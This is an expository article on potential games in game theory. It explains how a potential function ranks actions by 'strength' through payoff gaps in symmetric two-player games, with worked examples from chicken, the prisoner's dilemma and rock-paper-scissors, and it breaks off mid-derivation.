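# Potential games and the order of action strength in repeated games

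## What does it mean for one action to be stronger than another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. In a potential game, a single function gives the amount any player gains by changing their action while the others keep theirs. Many textbook models are potential games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest model of two firms choosing how much to produce, and games about paying for a public good.

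When the two players of a potential game have the same options and the same payoffs, each action can be assigned a number, called its strength. In any round, the player with the stronger action earns more than the other by exactly the difference between the two strengths. This matters most when the same players meet repeatedly, because a player in such a game can avoid falling far behind just by copying the opponent.

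### One round

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. A Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which no player could earn more by changing only their own action. When players play the same game repeatedly, the one-round game is called the stage game.

A two-player game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and swapping the actions swaps the payoffs. One function p then gives both players' payoffs. In each round, a player who plays x against y earns p(x, y), and the opponent earns p(y, x).

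*When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2014) uses the game of chicken as its first example. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better to go straight if the other swerves (4 instead of 3), and to swerve if the other goes straight (1 instead of 0). So the game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and in each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

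### The payoff gap

A Nash equilibrium rests on a comparison between what a player earned and what the same player could have earned. Strength rests on a different comparison, with what the opponent earned in the same round. The payoff gap is

D(x, y) = p(x, y) − p(y, x),

which is how much more the player of x earns than the player of y. Duersch and colleagues call it the relative payoff. Action x is stronger than action y if D(x, y) is positive. In chicken D(straight, swerve) = 4 − 1 = 3, so going straight is stronger than swerving, by 3.

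Two facts follow at once from the formula. An action has no gap against itself, D(x, x) = 0, and turning the pair round changes the sign, D(y, x) = −D(x, y). The gaps therefore form a symmetric zero-sum game of their own, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The same three authors noted in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the converse also holds: every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the gap game of some symmetric game. (Halve its payoffs, and the gaps of the halved game are the payoffs of the original.)

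Whether one action is stronger than another depends on the gap between the two players' payoffs, not on how much they earn. Two drivers who both go straight earn nothing, while two who both swerve earn 3 each, and the gap is zero in both cases. If each driver lost 100 in a crash, going straight would still be stronger than swerving by exactly 3, because a loss that falls equally on both players cancels out of the gap.

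A stronger action also doesn't have to be a good reply to anything the other player does. Suppose each player can pay 1 to make the other lose 2. If only one of them pays, the payer loses 1 and the other loses 2, so paying is stronger than not paying. But paying leaves a player 1 worse off than not paying, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is both stronger than cooperation and more profitable against either action, which is probably why the distinction is easy to miss.

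### From pairs to an order

With two actions, either one is stronger or they tie. With three or more, the pairwise comparisons might not form an order, meaning a list of all the actions in which no action is weaker than one further down.

Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games*, builds such a list from the top down. An action that loses to no other goes first, an action that loses to none of those remaining goes second, and so on until every action is listed. Ties don't prevent this, since either of two tied actions can go first if no other remaining action beats it.

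*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) gives a small example, a zero-sum game with three actions. Action 2 earns 2 against action 1 and 1 against action 3, and action 3 earns 1 against action 1. The loser's payoff is the negative of the winner's, so each gap is twice the winner's payoff: D(2, 1) = 4, D(2, 3) = 2 and D(3, 1) = 2. From strongest to weakest, the order is action 2, action 3, action 1.

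In rock-paper-scissors, the same procedure cannot place even a first action, because every action loses to another: paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Assigning numbers to the actions fails too. Paper would need a higher number than rock, scissors a higher number than paper, and rock a higher number than scissors, so rock's number would have to be higher than itself. The comparisons form a cycle even though each one is clear, since with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, every winning gap is 2.

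### Playing again and again

In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game in every round, forever. A strategy specifies what a player does in each round, possibly at random, given everything that has happened so far. Most work on strength assumes that players do not discount the future, so a unit of payoff in round one thousand counts as much as a unit in round one. A player's result is then the long-run average payoff, which is the average expected payoff over the first T rounds as T grows without bound.

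When a lead stops growing, averaging shrinks it toward zero as play continues. If one player gets ahead by 3 and the two earn the same from then on, the difference between their averages is 0.03 after a hundred rounds and 0.003 after a thousand. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) therefore adds up the payoff gaps instead of averaging them, so that the imitator faces an opponent who cares even about a lead won in a few rounds.

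Long-run average payoffs may also not exist, as an example in Ueda (2026), *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, shows. One player of the prisoner's dilemma copies the other's last action. The other cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, defects in rounds 4 to 9, cooperates in rounds 10 to 27, defects in rounds 28 to 81, and so on, with each block three times as long as the one before. The share of rounds spent cooperating keeps rising towards three quarters by the end of each cooperative block and falling towards one quarter by the end of each block of defection. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, both players' averages keep moving between about 2.5 and about 1.5. The players choose different actions only in the first round of each block (and perhaps in the first round of the game), and what one gains at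 one switch the other recovers at the next. The average gap between their payoffs therefore goes to zero, so the players' payoffs can be compared even though neither average has a limit.

Many of the strategies in this field are memory-one strategies, which choose the next action, or the probability of each action, based only on the last round's action profile. They also need a rule for the first round. The two that matter most here both work by copying.

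Tit-for-tat plays whatever the opponent played last round. It became famous through the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran on the prisoner's dilemma around 1980. Anatol Rapoport submitted the tournament version, which opened with cooperation. Duersch and colleagues allow any first action, because many games have no action that counts as cooperative. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, does the same and notes that this departs from the standard definition.

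The freedom to choose any first action makes the claims about copying harder to satisfy, since they have to hold from the worst possible start. It also means that tit-for-tat alone does not determine what the players earn. Suppose two tit-for-tat players play chicken. If both begin by swerving, they each earn 3 a round forever, and if both begin by going straight, they earn nothing. If they begin differently, they swap actions every round and average 2.5 each. In all three cases, the two players have the same average payoff.

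A player using imitate-if-better copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more last round, and otherwise repeats their own. Duersch and colleagues called this rule "imitate-the-best" in 2010, but renamed it "imitate-if-better" in the journal version, *Unbeatable imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012). The older name refers to a rule the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo had studied, which differs only in leaving the choice open after a tie.

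Here are both rules in chicken, each starting with a swerve, against an opponent who alternates between going straight and swerving.

| Round | Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Opponent's total lead over tit-for-tat | Imitate-if-better | Opponent's total lead over imitate-if-better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight | swerve | 3 | swerve | 3 |
| 2 | swerve | straight | 0 | straight | 0 |
| 3 | straight | swerve | 3 | straight | 0 |
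| 4 | swerve | straight | 0 | straight | −3 |

Tit-for-tat follows the opponent to the stronger action and back to the weaker one, whereas imitate-if-better follows only to the stronger action, so it switches once and then goes straight in every later round.

### Why the order matters to someone who copies

If finitely many actions can be ordered by strength, an imitator who switches only to stronger ones must eventually stop switching. From then on, the opponent never plays an action that beats the imitator's. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order. Against an imitator who opens with rock, an opponent can win every round by repeating the sequence paper, scissors, rock, because after each loss the imitator copies the winning action, which the opponent's next move beats. The opponent's lead grows by 2 a round without limit. Tit-for-tat does no better, because it makes the same moves as the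 imitator against an opponent who always wins.

In 2010, Duersch and colleagues gave an evolutionary reason to care about earning less than an opponent, as opposed to simply earning little. If rules of thumb compete and those with the highest payoffs survive, a rule that a clever opponent can exploit will not last, however well it does against others. That seems fair, but it is a reason to care about relative success when rules compete, and many situations are not like that. Ueda concedes that the difference between two players' payoffs does not always matter.

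In Chicken, finishing ahead and earning a high payoff can require very different play. Suppose an imitate-if-better player starts by swerving. An opponent who wants to finish ahead can go straight and gain a lead of 3, but must then go straight every round to keep it, and both players earn nothing for the rest of the game. An opponent who wants a high payoff swerves every round, and both earn 3 a round. The imitator's long-run average equals the opponent's in either case, but the opponent's aim, not the order of strength, determines whether that average is 0 or 3.

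### Who contributed what

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games in their 1996 paper *Potential Games*. They wanted to know when a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, and whether players who adjust step by step will reach one. Their potential tracks each player's gains from switching actions, and its definition does not involve comparing one player's payoff with another's.

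Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper made the connection to the payoff gap. They showed that an opponent can exploit imitate-if-better without limit only if the gaps contain a circle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In a later paper, they tied tit-for-tat to exact potentials, and in the proof they wrote the payoff gap as f(x) − f(y), where f assigns one number to each action. They drew on earlier results by Topkis and by Brânzei, Mallozzi and Tijs for this step.

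Masahiko Ueda, a physicist, came to the same games by studying zero-determinant strategies, which let one player force a linear relation between the long-run payoffs. His 2021 paper also gives each action a number but does not mention ranking; the ranking appears in the 2022 paper. The vocabulary of strength seems to start with *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023). There he calls the first action in the list the strongest, the last the weakest, and an earlier one "stronger" than a later one. In the concluding remarks he refers to "the order of strength of actions". In 2025 Ueda described potential games as games in which that order can be defined.

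The 2023 phrase applies beyond potential games, because actions can be ranked in every finite symmetric two-player game without a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The ranking gives the order of the actions but not the distances between them. Duersch and colleagues' f(x) gives both, and since they did not name it, "strength" is the obvious name to borrow. A ranking depends only on the signs of the payoff gaps, but f(x) exists only if the sizes of the gaps also add up. In Ueda's three-action game, for example, the gap of 2 between actions 2 and 3 and the gap of 2 between actions 3 and 1 add up to the gap of 4 between actions 2 and 1. The gaps add up in this way exactly when the game has a potential.

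## What is a potential game, and how can one recognise it?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the usual payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can assign the number 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to either action profile with one defector, and 3 to mutual defection. Whenever only one player switches actions, the number changes by exactly what that player gains or loses. Defecting against a cooperator earns a player 2 more (5 instead of 3), and the number goes from 0 to 2. Defecting against a defector earns 1 more (1 instead of 0), and the number goes from 2 to 3. A function with this property is an exact potential, and a game that has one is a potential game.

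### Four kinds of potential

Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper also defines three looser kinds of potential. In the table below, uᵢ is player i's payoff, P is the potential, z stands for the other players' actions, and player i switches from action y to action x.

| Kind | Condition, for every player and every switch |
|---|---|
| Exact | uᵢ(x, z) − uᵢ(y, z) = P(x, z) − P(y, z) |
| Weighted | uᵢ(x, z) − uᵢ(y, z) = wᵢ [P(x, z) − P(y, z)], with a positive weight wᵢ for each player |
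| Ordinal | uᵢ(x, z) > uᵢ(y, z) if and only if P(x, z) > P(y, z) |
| Generalized ordinal | if uᵢ(x, z) > uᵢ(y, z), then P(x, z) > P(y, z) |

An exact potential is a weighted potential whose weights all equal 1. A weighted potential is also ordinal, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, and every ordinal potential is a generalized one. Ewerhart (2017) points out in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* that none of these implications holds in reverse, as small examples show.

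Suppose the column player's payoffs in the dilemma double. If the row player defects first and the column player follows, their gains are 2 and 2, for a total of 4. If the column player defects first, the gains are 4 and 1, for a total of 5. An exact potential would have to rise by both 4 and 5 between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so none exists. But the old numbers 0, 2, 2 and 3 are still a weighted potential, with weight 1 for the row player and 2 for the column player.

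The lecture slides *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) give a prisoner's dilemma that has an ordinal potential but no exact one. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator 0, and mutual defection pays the row player 1 and the column player 2. An ordinal potential assigns 0 to mutual cooperation, 1 to each outcome with a lone defector, and 2 to mutual defection, so it rises exactly when the player who switches action gains. The game has no weighted potential either. The row player gains 1 by defecting whatever the column player does, so with a weighted potential the column player's gain from defecting would also be the same whatever the row player does. But that gain is 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector.

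The difference between ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials comes from ties.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From top left, the row player gains by moving to the bottom, then the column player gains by moving right, and then the row player gains by moving back to the top. Any generalized ordinal potential must increase with each move, and assigning 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the profiles in this order gives one. The game has no ordinal potential, because the column player is indifferent between top left and top right, so an ordinal potential would have to be equal at both.

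An exact potential is unique up to a constant. If P and Q are both exact potentials of a game, then whenever one player switches action, both change by the same amount as that player's payoff, so P − Q stays the same. Players switching one at a time can get from any profile to any other, so P − Q is the same at every profile. The dilemma's potential could therefore have started at any number instead of 0, but the payoffs fix the steps of 2 and 1. The payoffs constrain an ordinal potential much less. For example, the values 0, 1, 1 and 50 would also form an ordinal potential of the dilemma.

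*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) starts from an equivalent form of the exact definition. A game has an exact potential if and only if each player's payoff is the sum of a term common to all players, which is the potential, and a term that depends only on what the others do. In the dilemma, a player's payoff is the potential plus 3 if the opponent cooperates, and the potential minus 2 if the opponent defects. For example, a lone defector gets 2 + 3 = 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2 − 2 = 0. Both players therefore have reason to choose actions that raise the potential. The conflict between them is entirely in the other term, because defecting lowers that term in the opponent's payoff by 5, whatever the opponent does.

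### Why one-at-a-time improvement ends in equilibrium

Every finite potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Since there are finitely many action profiles, at least one maximizes the potential. No player can gain by switching away from such a profile, because a switch that benefited the player would raise the potential above its maximum. This argument uses only the fact that the potential rises when a player gains, so it covers all four kinds of potential game.

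Monderer and Shapley got a stronger result from the same fact. An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time switches and gains by it, though the switch needn't be the player's best one. The potential rises at every step, so the path never revisits a profile. In a finite game every improvement path must therefore end, which is called the finite improvement property. It can end only where no player can gain by switching, which is an equilibrium.

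The property also characterizes the weakest kind of potential, since every finite game that has it has a generalized ordinal potential. One such potential assigns each profile the number of other profiles from which some improvement path leads to it. If a player gains by switching from profile s to profile t, then s leads to t, and so does every profile that leads to s, so t has the higher number.

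The argument limits the length of such a path only by the number of profiles, which is more than a billion for thirty players with two actions each. It also depends on the players moving one at a time. In chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, a driver gains 1 by going straight against one who swerves, and also gains 1 by swerving against one who goes straight. The game therefore has an exact potential that is 0 when both drivers do the same thing and 1 when they do different things. If both are swerving and both switch to going straight because each would gain by doing so alone, they crash. If both then switch back to swerving for the same reason, they return to where they started and can repeat this forever.

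The guarantee of an equilibrium also depends on the game being finite. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, describes a game in which two players each name a positive whole number and earn their own number minus the other's. The sum of the two numbers is an exact potential, but there is no equilibrium because each player can always earn more by naming a higher number. Even continuous payoffs and bounded, closed sets of actions do not guarantee a potential with a maximum. Voorneveld constructs a game with an ordinal potential in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and payoffs are continuous, and proves that none of its ordinal potentials has a maximum.

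### Equilibria and the highest point of the potential

The highest point of a potential is an equilibrium, but there may be others. With an exact, weighted or ordinal potential, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when no single player's switch would raise the potential, and many profiles besides the highest can meet that condition. With a generalized ordinal potential, an equilibrium may fail it. In Voorneveld's example, every player always gets zero. Every profile is then an equilibrium, and any function is a generalized ordinal potential, so the function's peaks may leave out most of the equilibria.

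In an investment game from Yildiz's slides, the potential is highest at a different equilibrium from the one the players would prefer. Two players decide whether to invest. Each earns 0.4 if both invest, a player who invests alone loses 0.6, and a player who doesn't invest gets nothing.

| | Other invests | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to investing | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Payoff to not investing | 0 | 0 |
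| Potential if the player invests | 0.4 | 0 |
| Potential if the player does not | 0 | 0.6 |

Both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Both players earn more if both invest, but the potential is highest when neither does. Moving from neither to both lowers the potential by 0.2, because the first player to invest loses 0.6 and the second gains only 0.4 by following. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not would not invest, since investing would lose 0.1 on average. Game theorists call the equilibrium that such a player would choose risk-dominant.

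Some theories predict the equilibrium at which the potential is highest. Yildiz gives a theorem for games in which each player sees only a slightly noisy signal of the payoffs. Under further conditions, play approaches the maximum of the potential as the noise vanishes. This prediction requires a theory beyond the potential itself, and a higher potential does not necessarily mean that the players do better. In the dilemma, the potential rises from 0 to 2 to 3 while the players' combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2.

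### The four-step test

The doubled dilemma failed to have an exact potential because two routes between the same profiles gave different totals. Monderer and Shapley turned this into a complete test. Pick two players and two actions for each, and leave everyone else's actions alone. Let player i switch from x to x′, then player j from y to y′, then player i back to x and player j back to y. The game has an exact potential if and only if the changes in the payoff of whoever is switching always add up to zero:

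[uᵢ(x′, y) − uᵢ(x, y)] + [uⱼ(x′, y′) − uⱼ(x′, y)] + [uᵢ(x, y′) − uᵢ(x′, y′)] + [uⱼ(x, y) − uⱼ(x, y′)] = 0.

Here is the test applied to the prisoner's dilemma (C for cooperate, D for defect) and rock-paper-scissors (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie).

| Step | Dilemma | Change | Rock-paper-scissors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C to D, C | +2 | rock, rock to paper, rock | +1 |
| 2 | D, C to D, D | +1 | paper, rock to paper, scissors | +2 |
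| 3 | D, D to C, D | −1 | paper, scissors to rock, scissors | +2 |
| 4 | C, D to C, C | −2 | rock, scissors to rock, rock | +1 |
| Sum | | 0 | | 6 |

The prisoner's dilemma passes the test, and with two actions each there is no other cycle to check. The same payoff changes give its potential. Starting from 0 at mutual cooperation and adding each change in turn gives 2, then 3, then 2, then 0 again. Rock-paper-scissors fails the test. Every step in its cycle is a gain for the player who moves, so the players can keep improving around it forever, and the game doesn't have even a generalized ordinal potential.

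Checking cycles of four steps is enough, because if the changes in the moving player's payoff add up to zero around each of these, they also do so around any longer loop. When two neighbouring moves in a loop are made by different players, swapping their order leads to the same profile, and by the four-step condition the two changes have the same total. One can therefore keep swapping neighbouring moves until all of one player's moves come first, then all of the next player's, and so on. While only one player is moving, the changes add up to that player's last payoff minus the first, which is zero because the player finishes on the action they started with.

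If the payoff changes of the players who move sum to zero around every loop, then any two routes from a starting profile to another profile have the same total, and that total can serve as the potential at the second profile. *Potential Games* therefore gives a way to construct the function as well as a test for whether one exists. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) states the condition directly as path independence, meaning that the payoff changes from two players' moves must add up to the same amount whichever player moves first.

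When each player chooses a number from an interval and payoffs are smooth, the cycle can be a tiny rectangle. The test then becomes a condition on derivatives,

∂²uᵢ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

for every pair of players at every profile. In other words, a small increase in j's action must change the marginal payoff of i's action by as much as a small increase in i's action changes the marginal payoff of j's. Firms that choose how much to produce meet this condition only if demand is linear, as Yildiz notes.

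### The test and the payoff gap

Each of the four profiles appears twice in the four-step sum, once with player i's payoff and once with player j's, and always with opposite signs. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games*, accordingly write the two-player test entirely in terms of the differences between the players' payoffs. In a symmetric two-player game, the difference is the payoff gap D, and the condition is

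D(x′, y) − D(x′, y′) + D(x, y′) − D(x, y) = 0.

Whether a two-player game has a potential therefore depends only on the differences between the two players' payoffs, even though the definition of a potential does not involve comparing them. This is why a potential can also give each action a strength.

It follows that every symmetric game with two actions has an exact potential. In the only cycle, two of the gaps are zero because they are between an action and itself, and the other two cancel because they are the same gap with opposite signs. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) shows that a symmetric game with n actions per player has to meet (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 separate conditions to have an exact potential, which is none for two actions and one for three. Rock-paper-scissors fails its one condition because the three winning gaps of 2 add up to the 6 in the table instead of zero.

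When no such shortcut applies, checking every four-step cycle is more work than necessary. A game with two players and ten actions each has 2,025 of these cycles. Yuhta Hino showed that it is enough to check the cycles between actions that are neighbours in a fixed list, because any larger cycle is a sum of these. That leaves 81 cycles to check, or 36 if the game is symmetric.

Liu and Zhu prove that a game with more than two players has an exact potential if and only if every two-player game obtained by fixing the other players' actions has one. Even if one checks only neighbouring actions in these two-player games, some of the checks are redundant. In a game with three players and two actions each, for example, the eight action profiles are the corners of a cube, and the four-step cycles are its six faces. If the deviating players' payoff changes add up to zero around each of five faces,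 they must also do so around the sixth. Sandholm had worked out the smallest number of equations needed for any number of players and actions, and Liu and Zhu found a set of that size.

### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal found a potential for congestion games in 1973, long before Monderer and Shapley defined potential games in general. In a congestion game, players choose among facilities such as roads, and each player's payoff from a facility depends only on how many players use it.

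Suppose three drivers can each take either a bridge or a ring road. The bridge takes 10 minutes for one car, 20 for two and 30 for three, while the ring road always takes 25. Rosenthal's idea was to add up the travel times as if the drivers arrived one after another and each met only the traffic already there.

| Drivers on the bridge | Rosenthal's sum | Actual total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 75 |
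| 1 | 10 + 25 + 25 = 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 + 20 + 25 = 55 | 65 |
| 3 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 90 |

If a second driver switches from the ring road to the bridge, that driver's time falls from 25 minutes to 20, and the sum also falls by 5 minutes, from 60 to 55. The two changes are always equal because we can count the driver who moves as the last to arrive, and the last arrival's term in the sum is their actual travel time. Drivers want short trips, so the potential is minus the sum. In equilibrium two drivers use the bridge, although total travel time would be lowest with only one.

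If facility j gives each user a payoff of cⱼ(k) when k players use it, the potential is the sum, over all facilities in use, of cⱼ(1) + cⱼ(2) + … + cⱼ(nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of players using facility j.

Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential can be written as a congestion game. For the prisoner's dilemma, two facilities are enough, one for cooperators and one for defectors. The cooperators' facility gives 0 to a single user and 3 to each of two users, and the defectors' facility gives 5 to a single user and 1 to each of two. Rosenthal's sums are 0 + 3 = 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 + 5 = 5 when one player defects, and 5 + 1 = 6 for mutual defection. Subtracting 3 from each gives the potential 0, 2, 2, 3 again.

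Most games need more contrived facilities. For each profile, we can create a facility that a player uses whenever they play their action in that profile, and that yields the value of the potential at that profile only if every player uses it. Similar facilities account for the payoffs that depend only on others' actions. The equivalence is therefore one of mathematical form, and doesn't imply that players in a potential game compete for anything scarce.

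### Testing with averages

Sandholm's test uses whole payoff tables instead of cycles. In a two-player game, one subtracts from each entry in a player's table the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole table. The remainder is the part of the payoff that comes from the combination of actions and not from either action alone. The game has an exact potential if and only if this remainder is the same for both players.

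In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's payoffs average 1.5 and 3 in the two rows, 4 and 0.5 in the two columns, and 2.25 over the whole table. The remainder for mutual cooperation is 3 − 1.5 − 4 + 2.25 = −0.25. It is also −0.25 for mutual defection, and 0.25 for the other two profiles. The column player's remainders are identical, so this is a potential game. In rock-paper-scissors, every row and column averages zero, so each player's remainders are the same as their original payoffs. Because one player's payoffs are the negative of the other's, the remainders differ and the game is not a potential game.

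The averages also give the potential. It is the sum of the shared remainder, the row player's average payoff from their action minus their overall average, and the corresponding difference for the column player. For the dilemma, this gives −1.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.25, which is 0, 2, 2 and 3 shifted down by 1.75.

For games with more players, Sandholm splits the game into components, one for each possible group of active players, and treats everyone else as choosing each of their actions with equal probability. A potential exists exactly when the active players in each component all have the same payoffs, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs across components. However, he judged Hino's check of neighbouring actions to be a better computer procedure than his own because it needs less storage and preparation.

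### Why ordinal potentials are harder to find

These tests all add up payoff changes, so they do not work when only the signs of those changes matter. To show that a game has a generalized ordinal potential, one has to rule out improvement cycles of every length, not just those with four steps.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
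| Bottom | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Starting from the top left, the players can keep improving forever in a six-step loop through the profiles whose payoffs are not 0, 0. But no four-step loop consists only of improvements. Such a loop passes through all four profiles formed by two rows and two columns, and at least one of them has payoffs 0, 0. Either player gains by leaving that profile, and neither gains by moving into it.

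An ordinal potential also rules out cycles that mix gains with ties, as the earlier example with top and bottom showed. Voorneveld and Henk Norde proved in 1997 that a game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no such cycles and meets a further condition on how its profiles can be ordered. This further condition matters only in some infinite games.

The problem stayed open for longer with smooth payoffs. Monderer and Shapley wrote that they knew of no useful counterpart to the derivative test, and Ewerhart gave a partial answer two decades later. He studies very small loops around equilibria in the interior of the players' ranges of actions. Suppose the first player wants to do more when the second does more, but the second wants to do less when the first does more. Then the players can take turns improving their own payoffs and move in a circle around the equilibrium, so there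 is no ordinal potential of either kind. A game that passes this check may still have no ordinal potential, because the check only covers what happens close to an equilibrium.

### Games that almost have a potential

A game can fail the exact test by a little or by a lot. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) represents a game as a network in which the points are profiles and each link carries the amount a player would gain by switching. In a potential game, that amount is the difference in potential between the two profiles, like the difference in height between two places. In what the paper calls a harmonic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the gains circulate, and the gains and losses from leaving each profile cancel out. The paper proves that the flow of any finite game splits in exactly one way into a potential part and a harmonic part, and that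 the game has an exact potential when the harmonic part is zero.

In Yildiz's modified dilemma, for example, the payoff changes around the four-step cycle are 1, 2, −1 and −1. They add up to 1, but in a potential game they would add up to 0. The harmonic part spreads this excess evenly, with 0.25 on each link. Subtracting it leaves the potential part, 0.75, 1.75, −1.25 and −1.25, which adds up to 0. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) measures the size of each part by the sum of its squares and calls the potential part's fraction of the total the "potential share". This share is 6.75 out of 7, or about 96%, for the modified dilemma and 0% for rock-paper-scissors. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds a similar measure on the same split.

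A near-potential game is one whose payoffs are all within some amount ε of those of a potential game. At any equilibrium of the potential game, no player in the near-potential game can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) uses a related idea, the α-potential, a function whose changes match every payoff change to within α. Where this function is highest, no player can gain more than α by switching. When α is zero, the function is an exact potential.

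Candogan and colleagues also separate out the nonstrategic part of a game, the payoffs that players receive regardless of their own actions. Their example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go to the same event but prefer different ones. Giving the row player an extra 1 whenever the column player chooses a certain event changes the difference between the players' payoffs, but not their incentives, the equilibria or the potential.

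Two players in a potential game share the value of the potential, so it cancels in the difference between their payoffs. The nonstrategic part therefore matters more for comparing players than for finding equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector leads by 5 because the cooperator's action adds 3 to the defector's payoff and the defector's action takes 2 from the cooperator's.

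## How does a potential put the actions in order of strength?

Once the potential cancels, the payoff gap in a symmetric game is the difference between two numbers, one for each player's action. The strength of an action is the negative of its number.

### From the potential to the strengths

The derivation first shows that the potential is symmetric, meaning that P(x, y) = P(y, x). This isn't part of the definition of an exact potential, but *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* has a short proof. Suppose both players play y. If the row player switches to x, they gain p(x, y) − p(y, y), and the potential goes from P(y, y) to P(x, y). If the column player switches to x instead, they gain the same amount because the game is symmetric, and the potential goes from P(y, y) to P(y, x). An exact potential changes by the amount the switching player gains, so P(x, y) and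 P(y, x) must be equal.

Now let only the row player switch, against an opponent who keeps playing y. The row player's payoff and the potential change by the same amount, so the difference between them is the same for every x and can depend only on y. If we call this difference h(y), then

p(x, y) = P(x, y) + h(y).

This is Sandholm's version of the exact definition, applied to a symmetric game. The opponent, who plays y against x, earns

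p(y, x) = P(y, x) + h(x).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the potentials, because they are equal, and leaves D(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). With f(x) = −h(x), this becomes

D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y).

We found earlier that, in the prisoner's dilemma, h is 3 for cooperation and −2 for defection. The strengths are therefore −3 and 2, so defection is stronger by 5. Adding a constant to every strength doesn't change the gaps between them, so we can also give cooperation a strength of 0 and defection a strength of 5.

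### What a difference in strength measures

The term h(x) is what a player of x leaves to the opponent on top of the potential. An action is therefore strong to the extent that it leaves the opponent less. A switch usually changes the potential as well, though, and this part of the change affects both players equally. If a player switches from y to x while the opponent plays some action z, the player gains P(x, z) − P(y, z), and the opponent gains the same amount minus f(x) − f(y). Therefore

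f(x) − f(y) = the player's gain from the switch − the opponent's gain from the switch.

Here is that subtraction for a player of the prisoner's dilemma who switches from cooperating to defecting.

| Opponent's action | Player's gain | Opponent's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 |
| Defect | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 | 5 |

Both gains depend on the opponent's action, but the difference between them does not. In a game without a potential, the same switch could improve a player's relative position by 5 against one action and by 1 against another, so no single number could describe an action's strength.

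The harm to the opponent is measured relative to the change in the player's own payoff. A switch that raises the player's payoff by 3 and the opponent's by 1 therefore raises strength by 2, even though the opponent is better off. Strength can also rise when the player is worse off. If a switch lowers the player's payoff by 2 and the opponent's by 3, strength rises by 1. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives an example of this second kind.

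| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action A is strictly dominant: it earns a player more than any other action whatever the opponent does (here 4 instead of 2 against A, and 1 instead of 0 against B). Both players choosing A is the game's only equilibrium and gives each the highest payoff in the table. But when one player chooses A and the other chooses B, the A player earns 1 and the B player earns 2, so B is stronger by 1.

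Duersch and colleagues use this game to discuss evolutionary stability. In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer adapted the evolutionarily stable strategy to small populations whose members all play against one another. In a population of two, an action is stable in his sense if its player earns at least as much as the opponent, whatever the opponent plays. In a potential game, the stable action is the strongest one, or any of the strongest if several tie. In this example it is B, even though both players earn nothing when they both play B.

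### From strengths back to a potential

The derivation also works in reverse. Suppose someone has found numbers f(x) such that D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) for all pairs of actions. Then

P(x, y) = p(x, y) + f(y)

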